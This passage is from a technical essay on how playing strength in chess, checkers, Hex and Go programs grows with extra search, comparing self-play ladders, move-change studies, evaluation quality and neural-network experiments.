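The Stockfish ladder is less reliable. Its top match had only 100 games, and even if 80% of them were draws, which narrows the error, the true gain could be anywhere from −16 to +45 Elo. The lower half had 1,000 games per match, but the gain still drops from 277 to 86 Elo and then rises to 175, which is too much for sampling error. If time limits set every step, the copies in that part of the ladder had less than a second for 40 moves, so small delays may have greatly affected the results.

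Even so, the two programs seem to differ at the largest amounts of search. Over the last four doublings, Stockfish gained 97 Elo in total and Houdini gained 318. Each of the four Stockfish matches had 100 games, so by Heinz's formula the 95% upper limit for Stockfish's total gain is about 230 Elo. The post's author concluded that the slope depends on the program. One commenter asked whether Stockfish was better optimised for small amounts of computation. The author replied that Stockfish's developers mostly test changes in fast games, of around 30 seconds each, but that competitions reward strength in long games.

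### Fewer changed moves

Extra search can affect a game only when it changes the move. In 1985 Newborn proposed that when a deeper search selects a different move, that move is on average better. If so, researchers could estimate the gain from another ply by counting how often the selected move changes. Newborn had Belle search 447 positions to 11 plies, and his counts correlated closely with Thompson's match results.

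In "Crafty goes deep" (1997), Robert Hyatt and Newborn repeated the test with Hyatt's program Crafty, searching 347 positions to 14 plies. From 9 plies onwards, each additional ply still changed the move in 15–17% of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz (1998) obtained similar results with his own program, DarkThought, which changed its move 16% of the time on average at 11 to 14 plies. Between 30% and 50% of the new choices were "fresh ideas", moves that the program had not preferred at any earlier depth.

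With 347 positions, a measured rate of 16% could reflect a true rate from 12% to 20%, so a gradual decline would have been hard to see. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to 20 plies, and to 18 plies on a set of 4,500 opening positions. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game. Schröder (2002), in *The law of diminishing returns*, reported that his program Rebel changed its move less than 2% of the time from 16 plies on. He counted all of Rebel's searches, and a program reaches such depths most often in simple positions, so his figure probably understates how often Rebel would change its move in difficult ones.

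These counts help to explain the flattening, but they don't measure how much each change improves play. Switching between two equally good moves counts as one change, and so does replacing a losing move with a winning one. Crafty changed its move at a nearly constant rate from 9 to 14 plies, while Fritz's gain per ply fell from 118 to 84 Elo between 9 and 12 plies. These are different programs, but if both follow the same pattern, the later changes improved play less.

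### Draws and the approach to perfect play

Better play also produces more draws. A player who makes a losing mistake on 5% of moves has a 95% chance of making at least one in 60 moves. That chance falls to 45% if the rate is 1%, and to 11% if it is 0.2%. A deeper search that halves the rate of mistakes therefore decides fewer games when mistakes are already rare.

This may be why the early experiments found no flattening. Junghanns and colleagues argued that chess does have diminishing returns, but that programs searching up to nine plies make so many errors that the effect doesn't show in match scores. Self-play games are also unusually long, so the deeper-searching copy has more chances to exploit an error. Heinz doubted that their evidence would survive strict statistical testing, but the rising share of draws in his own matches fits their explanation. The explanation also suggests that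 a poor program may gain more from another ply than a good one, because it has more mistakes to correct.

The Houdini results make it possible to separate draws from other causes of the shrinking gain. When the deeper copy had 4,000 nodes, it won 11 games for each one it lost. That ratio fell to about 4 by the doubling from 1 to 2 million nodes and then stayed between 3.6 and 4.1, even though the gain kept shrinking from 93 to 68 Elo. At the highest node counts, the extra search still had a clear effect on decisive games, but more games were drawn. Laskos also thought that the ratio was roughly constant for longer searches, although one of his fitted curves had it falling slowly to 1.27.

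Draws put a limit on how far ratings can rise. Regan asks us to imagine a strong program that can draw a fraction *d* of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. Its expected score is then at least *d*/2, so on the Elo scale no opponent can be more than

400 · log₁₀((2 − *d*)/*d*)

points ahead of it. A program that draws half its games against perfect play is at most 191 points below it, and one that draws 90% is at most 35 points below. Regan suspects that this ceiling may be close in chess but higher in Go, where games are long and a small difference can decide them.

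Laskos estimated a much higher rating for perfect play, about 4,810 Elo. He fitted a curve to the gains from doubling the search, then added the predicted gains from all further doublings to Houdini's rating of about 3,170 on a standard list. By Regan's formula, the gap of 1,640 points means Houdini would draw no more than one game in 6,300 against a perfect player. That seems very low for a program that drew two-thirds of its games against a copy with twice the search, though a perfect player would be a far harder opponent. The estimate also depends heavily on the curve. Another forum member summed Laskos's simpler formula and got about 4,540 to 4,590.

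Uri Blass raised a further objection to adding up the steps. He guessed that a match between copies with *N* and 4*N* nodes would show a smaller difference than the sum of two separate doublings, so adding many small steps would exaggerate the total. Laskos expected any discrepancy to go the other way. Matches across several doublings could settle the question, but Laskos had played only adjacent levels.

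By March 2026, Blass was claiming that doubling the speed had once given about 70 Elo but now gave the top chess programs almost none. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, syzygy (2026) questioned this and pointed out that doubling the speed is equivalent to doubling the thinking time. They disagree partly about what to measure, because a longer search may find better moves without changing the result of a game that would have been a draw anyway.

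### Chinook and checkers

Checkers programs reached this stage earlier. In 1992 Chinook, which already searched at least 19 plies on average, lost a match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, by two wins to four with 33 draws. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues argued in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (1993) that searching deeper eventually stops being worth the extra computation, and that checkers was close to that point. They called their evidence anecdotal. For the 1994 rematch the Chinook team had hardware that let the program search at least two plies deeper, but they expected further progress to come mainly from better knowledge.

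The self-play evidence for this view was also weak at first. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, calculated that Chinook's 40-game matches had error margins of five or six percentage points, too large to establish the result. He then repeated the experiment with his own checkers program in much longer matches and found the same flattening, now statistically significant.

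Fierz thought the cause was specific to checkers. Captures are compulsory, so pieces leave the board quickly, and the programs had databases giving the exact result of every position with few pieces. Searches reach these databases even from the opening, and a program cannot make a losing mistake once it can look up the result. Fierz estimated that a checkers program can go wrong only in the first 10 to 20 moves, against perhaps 100 in chess. Looking ten plies deeper might cut the number of such moves from 20 to 10 in checkers but only from 100 to 90 in chess. Even if each extra ply prevented the same share of mistakes in the remaining moves, it would prevent fewer mistakes per game.

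Fierz reasoned that if endgame databases were the only cause of diminishing returns in checkers, chess would not show the same pattern. But the chess program Fritz 6 had already shown it without any endgame tables. The databases may still explain why returns diminished so early in checkers.

### Limits of the evaluation function

A poor evaluation function could also reduce the gain from deeper search, as it did in the rook endgame that Sadikov and his co-authors studied. If the function scores the worse of two plans higher, extra plies will not correct the choice when the consequences still lie beyond the search. Chinook, a strong program, had a similar weakness. Its programmers examined positions where hidden tactics made its evaluation badly wrong, and found that one kind of combination accounted for about half of the errors. A table of these combinations and a few added patterns removed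 roughly three-quarters of the major errors without faster hardware.

The ratio of wins to losses gives some indication of the cause. If the evaluation function had limited both copies to the same level, they would make losing mistakes equally often, and the deeper copy would win about as many games as it lost. At 16 million nodes, Houdini's deeper copy still won about four times as many games as it lost. Fritz's deeper copy won 5.6 times as many as it lost at seven plies and 3.0 times as many at twelve, so its advantage was shrinking in decisive games too. Neither program had reached a plateau, and draws account for most of Houdini's recent decline.

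This test cannot detect a misjudgement that both copies share. If Houdini's evaluation function underrates a certain kind of attack, both copies might avoid it and draw a game that another opponent would have won. A high share of draws in self-play can therefore mean either that both copies play well or that neither can exploit the other's mistakes.

### Why self-play can exaggerate the gain

Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, explains why a gain in self-play may not carry over to other opponents. The copy that searches deeper finds nearly everything the shallower copy does and a little more, so it is well placed to refute the shallower copy's plans. Another program has different knowledge, so its games against the deeper copy depend on differences in judgement as well as depth. Nerici expected the gain to be smaller still against humans, who differ more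 from programs than programs do from each other.

The figure of 35 Elo per doubling in the discussion's title comes from the Swedish rating list SSDF, which tests a variety of programs against each other. That is about a third of the gain in the Zugzwang self-play matches. But newer programs on faster machines had probably reached a level where each doubling adds less, so self-play may not explain the whole difference.

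In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Kaufman quotes a test in which Laskos had Komodo 5 play Houdini 3. Houdini always had one second per move, while Komodo had half a second, one, two or four. Komodo gained 107, 93 and 81 Elo from the three doublings, with 2,000 to 4,000 games at each setting. These gains are similar to those in the upper part of the Houdini ladder, so large gains do not occur only in self-play. To measure how much self-play exaggerates the gains, Komodo would also have to play copies of itself at the same time limits.

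A 2013 study used 20-ply searches by Houdini 1.5a to assess the moves that grandmasters played in that year's Candidates Tournament, then related other search depths to human ratings. Deeper search had diminishing returns on the human rating scale too.

### The missing comparison

All these experiments keep the evaluation function fixed, so they do not show how a worse one would have changed the gains. Houdini 3 gained 1,763 Elo over the twelve doublings that both ladders cover, and Stockfish 8 gained 1,399. The programs also differ in how they order moves and extend or reduce lines, and the two experimenters ran their matches differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to evaluation. The ratings also do not measure the quality of either evaluation function separately from the search that uses it.

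The same problem affects comparisons between old and new programs, such as *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, since both search and evaluation improve over time. Guid and Bratko found that diminishing returns depend on the quality of the evaluation function by comparing three programs, not by playing one program against copies of itself. To isolate the effect in matches, an experimenter would have to run the same search with a good and a poor evaluation function and measure the gain from each doubling of the amount of search with both.

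## Experiments that change the evaluation as well as the search

In 1990, Hans Berliner and three colleagues varied both evaluation and search, using two versions of a chess machine that contained different amounts of chess knowledge. Before then, the evidence on whether deeper search could make up for missing knowledge came mostly from games between unrelated programs. At the 1980 computer world championship in Linz, Thompson's Belle tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that searched only selected moves, and then won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* describes this as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. But Belle and Chaos also differed in their hardware and search methods, and a playoff is a very small sample.

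White (1988) extrapolated from several microcomputer programs and conjectured that deep search with a simple evaluation is equivalent to shallow search with a complicated one, although programs that search deeper may be harder for humans to beat. Even if he was right, a programmer would still need to know how much extra search makes up for a given loss of knowledge.

### Hitech and Lotech

In *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs*, Berliner, Goetsch, Campbell and Ebeling compared their chess machine, Hitech, with Lotech, a variant with part of its chess knowledge removed. Both played at fixed depths from four to nine plies, which made twelve versions. Every pair of versions played a 16-game match, for a total of 66 matches and 1,056 games, 576 of them between a Hitech and a Lotech.

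Heinz reports that Hitech gained 195 Elo per ply on average and Lotech 232. Lotech, which had the weaker evaluation, thus gained 37 Elo more per ply, or 185 Elo more between four and nine plies if the averages hold over the whole range. At a branching factor of 5.5, the average gains amount to 79 Elo per doubling of search compute for Hitech and 94 for Lotech.

The averages also imply that Lotech was at least 185 points behind at four plies. With a smaller gap, it would have been ahead at nine plies, and removing useful knowledge shouldn't make a program stronger at the same depth. A gap of 250 points at four plies, for example, would have shrunk to 65 at nine.

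These figures are uncertain because each match had so few games. Each version played 176 games in total, but many were against much stronger or weaker versions, and lopsided games are little help in measuring small differences. If neighbouring versions were about 200 points apart, a rough calculation puts the standard error of the change in the gap at 80 to 100 points. The narrowing of 185 points is then about two standard errors, so it may be real but is far from certain. Heinz judged the experiment's results not statistically significant. He saw possible signs of diminishing returns from six plies onwards but no clear trend at greater depths.

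Berliner and his co-authors concluded that small increases in depth do not close an existing knowledge gap. Their data support this when both programs search one ply deeper, since a gap of 250 points then shrinks only to 213. But if only Lotech searches one ply deeper, it gains 232 points and almost catches up, though it searches 5.5 times as many nodes. One or two extra plies for Lotech would fail to close the gap only if it were several hundred points wide.

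They also concluded that projections from self-play overestimate the gain from deeper search. This matters here because the figure of 232 points per ply comes from a tournament among closely related programs. At that rate, Lotech needs 1.08 extra plies, or 6.3 times as many nodes, to make up 250 points. If the gain against unrelated opponents were only half as large, Lotech would need 2.2 extra plies and about 39 times as many nodes. The games between Hitech and Lotech are only a partial check on this, since the two programs differed only in the knowledge that Lotech lacked.

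### The trade-off graph and the noisy oracle

A trade-off graph plots the amount of search against the amount of knowledge, covering the combinations between Shannon's two extremes. Each curve joins combinations that give equal playing strength, so it shows how much extra search a program needs to make up for a given loss of knowledge.

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, proposed a revised version of this graph and supported it with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers. They used a new measure, the "noisy oracle", which is a source of answers that are sometimes wrong. No perfect oracle exists for most chess positions, so measuring the quality of a program's decisions means comparing them with an imperfect reference. Match results are another option, but they also depend on how long the games last and how well the opponent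 punishes mistakes.

Junghanns and colleagues found that each additional ply brought a smaller benefit in Othello and checkers matches. In chess matches, the deeper program kept scoring between 70% and 80%, a lead of 147 to 241 Elo, with no visible downward trend by nine plies. The score of the deeper copy of The Turk rose steadily from six plies onwards. The chess results suggested that a chess program's strength increases linearly with depth, which would contradict a trade-off graph with diminishing returns.

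Junghanns and Schaeffer called the linear results misleading. They attributed these results to properties of chess and of chess programs rather than to the relation between search and knowledge. Two of these properties, discussed in the previous section, are the programs' frequent errors and the length of self-play games.

Frequent errors can hide diminishing returns. Suppose each extra ply halves a program's serious mistakes, from 16 per game to 8, then to 4, then to 2. In a match between two copies searching one ply apart, the shallower copy always makes twice as many mistakes, so the score may stay about the same even though the first extra ply removes eight mistakes per game and the third only two. Once both copies make fewer than one serious mistake per game, many games have no decisive error and the score moves towards 50%.

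If this explanation is right, the rating curve of a program with a poor evaluation function should stay straight for longer, because the program starts with more mistakes. Lotech's larger average gain fits this prediction, but 16 games per match are too few to show whether its curve also bent later than Hitech's.

### The price of lost knowledge

If the gain per doubling shrinks as search increases, an engine that already searches more needs more extra computation to make up for the same loss of knowledge. The Houdini 3 ladder in the previous section can illustrate this. Suppose a worse evaluation function lowered Houdini's rating by 200 Elo at every amount of search.

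| Nodes per move with the good evaluation | Doublings needed to regain 200 Elo | Increase in nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| 64,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 times |
| 1 million | 2.4 | 5.1 times |
| 2 million | 2.6 | 6.2 times |

Doubling the search from 4,000 nodes adds 280 Elo, so less than one doubling is enough. From 1 million nodes, the first two doublings add only 93 and 79 Elo, so the program also needs part of a third.

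The table assumes that the missing knowledge is equally important at every depth. Lotech's results suggest that some of it matters less when the search is deeper. If the loss fell from 200 Elo at 4,000 nodes to 100 at 1 million, the program would need 1.1 doublings at 1 million nodes, or 2.1 times as many nodes. The extra search needed to make up the loss would still rise with depth, but much more slowly than in the table. If the missing knowledge became more important with depth, it would rise faster than in the table.

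Applying knowledge also takes time, which experiments at fixed depth don't take into account. A simpler evaluation function can therefore win at equal time even if a richer one wins at every fixed depth. Hitech, however, benefited from its extra knowledge without having to search less deeply.

Searching within simulated games can be worth the extra time. In Lines of Action, a board game in which players try to connect all their pieces, a Monte Carlo program was changed to choose each move in its simulated games with a two-ply search. It ran fewer than half as many simulations but scored about 60% against earlier versions, a lead of about 70 Elo. With an equal number of simulations, its lead would presumably have been larger.

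### Crafty and Rybka

Guid and Bratko compared chess programs by counting how often a deeper search changes the chosen move. The workshop version of their paper, *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper* (2007), covers two programs, Crafty 19.2 and Rybka 2.2n2, and the journal version adds a third, Shredder. The programs searched each position after move 12 from world championship games to every depth from 2 to 12 plies.

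*How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of Chess Champions?* (Guid, Pérez and Bratko, 2007), in the same workshop volume, gives an example of what they were counting. It follows Crafty's choices in a position from the 1961 match between Botvinnik and Tal. Crafty preferred the same bishop capture at every depth from two to seven plies. It switched to a rook move at eight plies, back to the capture at nine, to a different rook move at ten and back to the capture at eleven. At twelve plies it chose the knight move that Tal had played. Crafty changed its move in five of the ten steps, and three of the changes were fresh ideas.

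Guid and Bratko grouped the positions by the program's own evaluation at 12 plies, which they treated as the position's true value. The table shows how often searching one more ply changed the move in positions evaluated at 0 to 1 pawn and in those evaluated at 2 pawns or more.

| Search depth | Crafty, 0 to 1 pawn | Rybka, 0 to 1 pawn | Crafty, 2 pawns or more | Rybka, 2 pawns or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
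| 2 to 3 plies | 36.0% | 28.6% | 37.4% | 22.4% |
| 4 to 5 plies | 33.2% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% |
| 6 to 7 plies | 30.5% | 24.0% | 26.2% | 16.3% |
| 8 to 9 plies | 27.8% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 14.5% |
| 11 to 12 plies | 23.2% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 12.2% |

Rybka, which was rated more than 250 points above Crafty on the SSDF list, changed its move less often than Crafty at every depth. Guid and Bratko thought Rybka was probably stronger because it had a better evaluation function. They concluded that returns from deeper search diminish earlier when the evaluation function is better, so a weaker evaluation function should leave more for deeper search to correct.

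That conclusion is about when extra search stops changing moves, and it doesn't follow that the gain in Elo falls faster for Rybka. In the positions with evaluations from 0 to 1 pawn, the rate of changes fell by 36% for Crafty between the first and last rows of the table, and by 34% for Rybka. Newborn's hypothesis, which Guid and Bratko quote, links these rates to rating gains:

gain from ply *d* + 1 = gain from ply *d* × (change rate at *d* + 1 ÷ change rate at *d*)

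If the third ply is worth 200 Elo to each program, the formula makes the twelfth worth 129 Elo to Crafty and 133 to Rybka, a difference well within sampling error. According to this formula, the two programs' gains shrink at about the same rate.

The formula only compares a program with itself. Concluding that Crafty gains more than Rybka from the same ply also requires assuming that an average change of move is worth the same in both programs. Rybka's gain from the twelfth ply would then be 18% smaller than Crafty's. But this assumption may not hold, because a program with a poor evaluation function may more often replace a good move with a worse one, or switch back and forth between equally good moves.

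Counting only fresh ideas removes some of this switching. In the same positions, the fourth ply produced a fresh idea 25.8% of the time for Crafty and 19.5% for Rybka. For the twelfth ply, the rates were 7.5% and 6.5%. An extra ply may therefore be much more likely to find a new move with a weak evaluation function than with a strong one when the search is shallow, but only slightly more likely when it is deep.

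### What else differed between the programs

Guid and Bratko compared Crafty and Rybka rather than changing the evaluation function inside one program. The two programs also had different rules for extending and reducing lines, so a nominal ply did not mean the same in both. A program that searches forcing lines beyond its nominal depth may find a better move earlier and so change its choice less often at greater depths. Part of the difference in the table could therefore come from search.

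The programs also grouped the positions differently. Crafty evaluated 21% of its positions as at least two pawns better for one side, and Rybka only 8%, so the two programs' positions in each column are partly different. Crafty also searched more positions in all, about 48,000 to Rybka's 40,500. These differences are unlikely to explain all of the gap between the programs' rates, because Rybka's were lower in both columns, but they make the exact size of the gap hard to interpret.

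The choice of positions can matter as much as the program. At the twelfth ply, Crafty changed its move in 23.2% of positions evaluated at 0 to 1 pawn and 17.9% of those evaluated at 2 pawns or more. This gap of 5.3 percentage points is larger than the gap between Crafty and Rybka in the 0 to 1 pawn group. The stage of the game had a similar effect. Among positions within half a pawn of equality, Crafty's rate at the twelfth ply was 25.3% before move 20 and 19.3% after move 50. The amount of material mattered less, and only positions with very few pieces differed slightly from the rest.

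These rates also give a rough estimate of how much deeper Crafty had to search before its choices were as stable as Rybka's. In positions evaluated at 0 to 1 pawn, Crafty changed its move 23.2% of the time at the twelfth ply, and Rybka changed its move 22.9% of the time at the eighth. Crafty was therefore about four plies behind, which would mean searching 16 times as many nodes at a branching factor of 2. But stable choices are not necessarily good ones, because a program can settle early on the wrong move.

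Guid, Pérez and Bratko estimated that Crafty searching about 20 plies would play about as well as the strongest programs did under ordinary tournament conditions. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't show how much Crafty's weaker evaluation function weakened its play, because the other programs had better searches too.

### Whether a weaker evaluation lowers the slope

In the Hitech experiment, the weaker evaluation function lowered ratings overall but seems to have increased the rating gain from extra search. The comparison of Crafty and Rybka is consistent with this if a change of move is worth about the same in both programs. Neither experiment shows that a poor evaluation function makes extra search less useful at depths of up to 12 plies. But a program's mistakes can have different causes, and search corrects some better than others.

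A hypothetical program makes four tactical mistakes and one positional mistake per game. Searching one ply deeper halves the tactical mistakes, but the positional one remains because its consequences lie far beyond the search. A programmer can weaken the evaluation function by removing tactical knowledge, which raises the tactical mistakes to eight, or by removing positional knowledge, which raises the positional mistakes to five. Either way, the weakened program makes nine mistakes per game before the extra ply.

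| Extra plies | Original program | Less tactical knowledge | Less positional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

With no extra search, both weakened programs make 1.8 times as many mistakes as the original. After three extra plies, the program without the tactical knowledge makes 1.3 times as many, and the one without the positional knowledge makes 3.7 times as many. If ratings depend on these ratios, the first program gains more rating from extra search than the original does, and the second gains less.

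Chinook's misjudgment of combinations in checkers was a tactical weakness, while Regan's endgame with a bishop and knight against a rook exposes one that is closer to positional. A program that counts pieces will keep overrating White until its search reaches a capture or a position in the databases, which may be dozens of moves away.

In the rook endgame that Sadikov and his co-authors studied, deeper search helped most when the evaluation was moderately noisy, and less when it was almost exact or too noisy for the program to force mate. Weakening a nearly perfect evaluation should therefore increase the gain from search at first, while weakening a very poor one may reduce it.

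Search makes even random evaluations useful in chess, because its results reflect the number of available moves. The effect of a weaker evaluation function depends on what information the search can still find in the rest of the tree.

How soon a search reaches exact results depends on the game. Checkers programs reach them early, so deeper search can make up for much of the knowledge missing from the evaluation function. A chess program in the middle game relies on its evaluation function for longer. A flat self-play curve in checkers is therefore consistent with poor evaluation causing only a small loss, but in chess it may mean that the program keeps making the same positional mistakes.

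The range of search depths also matters, and most of these experiments stopped at 9 to 12 plies. Sadikov and Bratko (2007), in *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again*, avoided this limit by using chess endgames with few pieces, where programs can search as deeply as needed. They confirmed that chess has diminishing returns and found that a program's knowledge affects when they begin. According to Guid and Bratko, returns diminished earlier for the program with more knowledge. Sadikov and Bratko suspected that the same would happen with more pieces on the board.

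A search that reaches the end of every line doesn't need an evaluation function, so in these endgames the better-informed program must eventually lose its advantage. That program may also gain less from the last plies because it already plays nearly as well as possible. In the middle game, where no program comes close to searching every line to the end, a weaker evaluation function could still make the rating curve steeper at first and flatter later.

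## Neural evaluators given more search

Neural networks make it easier to study evaluation and search separately. Crafty and Rybka differed in both, but an experimenter can freeze one network and vary only the search, or run the same search with a better and a worse network. DeepMind tested its Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search, and later experiments in chess and Hex have tested many levels of search in between.

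### Policy and value networks

Most of the programs in these experiments follow AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. For each position, each program's network outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives every legal move a probability, which is high for moves that look promising. The value predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program plays against itself to train the policy to imitate the choices of its own search and the value to predict how the games end.

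Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. It works like UCT, except that the policy guides the exploration, and at each step it chooses the move with the highest

Q + *c* · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, and P is the policy's probability for the move. N and n are again the visits to the position and to the move, and *c* is the exploration constant. Suppose that *c* is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with a probability of 40% and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.10 added to its average value. A move with a probability of 5% and 2 visits gets a bonus of 0.25, so the search tries it next unless its average value is more than 0.15 lower than the first move's.

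More search can correct a poor policy, because the bonus for a move with high policy probability shrinks as the search visits it more, and the search then tries moves with lower probability. More search can also average out random errors in the value estimates, but not systematic ones.

### One chess network from no search to 100,000 searches

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess network with 6.32 million parameters from random weights. Training took 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. He then matched the network against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of nodes per move. Each match had 100 games, with the network playing 50 openings once as each colour. Braun defines a search as one pass down the tree, which usually ends with the network evaluating one new position.

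| Searches per move | Stockfish nodes | Score | Rating | 95% interval | Elo per doubling since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 44% | 1,658 | 1,608–1,710 | – |
| 100 | 10,000 | 48% | 2,456 | 2,400–2,512 | – |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 45% | 2,925 | 2,875–2,977 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 52% | 3,114 | 3,065–3,163 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 53% | 3,251 | 3,206–3,297 | 41 |

Search added 1,593 points in total, half of them in the first 100 searches. Some of that early gain comes from using the network's value output rather than from looking ahead, because without search the program ignores that output and plays the policy's top-ranked move.

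The last tenfold increase added 137 points. If the two matches are treated as independent, the 95% range is about 70 to 204, not counting any error in the opponents' ratings. Braun took those ratings from a curve in Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021). He ran matches against two Stockfish opponents at each level and used the more even match. With the easier opponent at every level, the last gain is 179 points.

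In the larger searches, Braun also let the program follow several lines at once to save time, 4 at 10,000 searches and 16 at 100,000, so it chose some lines before it had the results of others. In a separate test at 1,000 searches, this lowered playing strength by 19 Elo with 4 lines and 45 with 16. The loss is probably smaller in a larger search, but the true slope at the top may be a little steeper than the table's.

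Braun also ran a frozen network with 200 to 1,600 searches against a single opponent. The network's score rose from 31.8% to 74.8%. The first doubling added about 158 Elo and the next two about 82 each. Even with 600 searches, the network's choice matched its 10,000-search choice in only 72.4% of positions, so a longer search could still change many of its choices.

### A weaker network in the same search

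Braun also trained a smaller student network on positions and search results saved from self-play. It has about 470,000 parameters, and the full model has 13.4 times as many. The student reached 2,697 Elo (95% interval 2,640–2,753) with 10,000 searches and 2,873 (2,819–2,935) with 100,000.

The student gained 176 points from the last tenfold increase, 39 more than the full model, but it was still 378 points behind. With 100,000 searches it was 241 points weaker than the full model with 10,000. To make up the 417 points between the two networks at 10,000 searches, at 176 points per tenfold, the student would need

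10^(417/176) ≈ 234

times as many searches, or about 2.3 million per move.

This estimate is very rough. The 95% range for the student's gain is about 95 to 257 points, which puts the multiplier anywhere between 42 and 24,000. Diminishing returns would make the multiplier larger. If the student's gain shrinks with each tenfold increase in search as fast as the full model's gain last did, from 189 to 137 points, the student needs about 2,000 times the search.

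Accounting for the choice of opponent moves the estimate in the other direction. The student played both matches against Stockfish with 20,000 nodes and scored 73% in the second. The full model scored 67% against the same opponent, but testing it against a stronger one produced a rating 102 points higher. If the student's upper rating is too low by the same amount, its gain was 278 points and the multiplier falls to about 32, before accounting for any diminishing returns.

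The figures also do not establish that the weaker network gains more from added search. The two gains differ by 39 points, with a margin of error of about 105. The student followed 4 lines at once in both matches, while the full model went from 4 to 16, which may have reduced the full model's gain.

Two earlier pairs of networks allow a comparison with less search. In the first, a student with 1.33 million parameters trailed its teacher by 176 Elo when both had 25 searches, and by 258 when both had 250. Braun concludes that deeper search amplified the teacher's better judgement. The better network gained more from extra search here, while the final pair suggests the opposite. But all the positions in this student's training data had the same side to move, which may have hurt it more in a deeper search. Braun also warns that the teacher had trouble converting won positions.

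The second pair shows more directly how much extra search makes up for a weaker evaluator. A student 13.2 times smaller than its teacher trailed by 291 Elo when both had 64 searches. With the teacher still at 64, the student trailed by 166 Elo at 186 searches and matched the teacher at 850, 13 times as many. These figures imply a gain of about 80 Elo per doubling of search, in line with the frozen-network test.

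The student's measured speed advantage allowed it to run only 2.9 times as many searches in the same time (186 against 64), not 13 times as many, because the work on the tree and the overhead of each evaluation don't shrink with the network. If the final student has a similar advantage, running 234 times the full model's 10,000 searches would take it about 80 times as long.

### Training data, network size and search

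The frozen chess network Alsakka tested had 3.45 million parameters, about half as many as Braun's, and gained about 58 Elo per doubling of search. Given the margins of error on his ratings, the gain could be anywhere from 24 to 93 Elo. Braun's full model gained 57 Elo per doubling between 1,000 and 10,000 searches, so the two studies agree well for such different projects.

Alsakka also trained the same kind of network on 50 million positions instead of 394 million. This network was weaker but gained more from 800 simulations. Its score rose 333 points, from 2298 to 2631, while the network trained on all the data gained 286. This narrowed the gap between the two networks from 150 points to 103. Making the network larger had no clear effect. With the full data and 800 simulations, the original network scored 2734, a version with 1.4 times as many parameters scored 2794, and one with twice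 as many scored 2766.

None of these smaller differences is reliable. Alsakka's ratings come from 20 to 80 games at each level of Stockfish, and he reports that they once misled him. A modified search seemed to match the ordinary one in a fraction of the time, but in thousands of games between the two, it was about 200 Elo weaker with the same number of simulations. The paper has not been peer reviewed. When a forum member asked whether a language model had written it, Alsakka answered that the experiments were his own but that he had relied heavily on a language model for the text.

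One of Alsakka's tests is relevant to the difference between random and systematic errors. Instead of giving one network 600 simulations, he averaged the values of several networks over 200 simulations, for the same total computation. The averaged evaluator scored 60 points lower. Alsakka attributes this to the networks making the same mistakes, so that averaging removes little of the error. But cutting a search to a third should alone lower the score by more than 60 points, so the averaging may have helped somewhat. A 60-point difference is too small on his scale to settle the question.

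Alsakka's curve had not flattened at 12,800 simulations, but Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480*, reported a much flatter curve at higher node counts. In this informal test by a user, a network for Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gained only 1 to 7 Elo per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move. The network's own errors may limit the search at that point, but frequent draws between strong players can also flatten a curve.

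### Trading training for search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 games. An existing program can play perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each snapshot was.

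With a 64-node search, the best rating for a given amount of training followed

R = 510 · log₁₀(F) − 430 · *s* − 4,400

until it reached zero. F is the training compute in floating-point operations and *s* is the width of the board. On the 9×9 board, 10^15 operations give a rating of −620 and ten times as many give −110. At the lower end the formula stops where networks play no better than at random.

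Jones then kept the snapshots fixed and varied their search from 1 to 512 nodes. Each snapshot's strength followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. For equal strength on the 9×9 board, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the search. Since log₁₀(15) is about 1.18, this amounts to

search compute × (training compute)^1.18 = constant

for a given rating. A tenfold increase in training is worth about 510 points, so on the steep part of the curve a doubling of search is worth about 130.

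Training and search can replace each other only within limits. With about 34 times the training, a snapshot that searches 64 nodes can cut its search to one node, the minimum, without losing strength. Training beyond that makes the program stronger but saves no search. In the other direction, replacing a tenfold increase in training would take the 64-node search to 960 nodes, which is beyond the range that Jones tested. And because the curves flatten at the top, a poorly trained snapshot may stop improving with more search before it catches a better one.

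Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and was surprised that the two could replace each other so evenly. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's evaluations across all the positions it may meet. Whether extra compute is better used for training or search then depends on how many moves the program will play, because training is done once and search is repeated on every move.

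### A language model guiding the search

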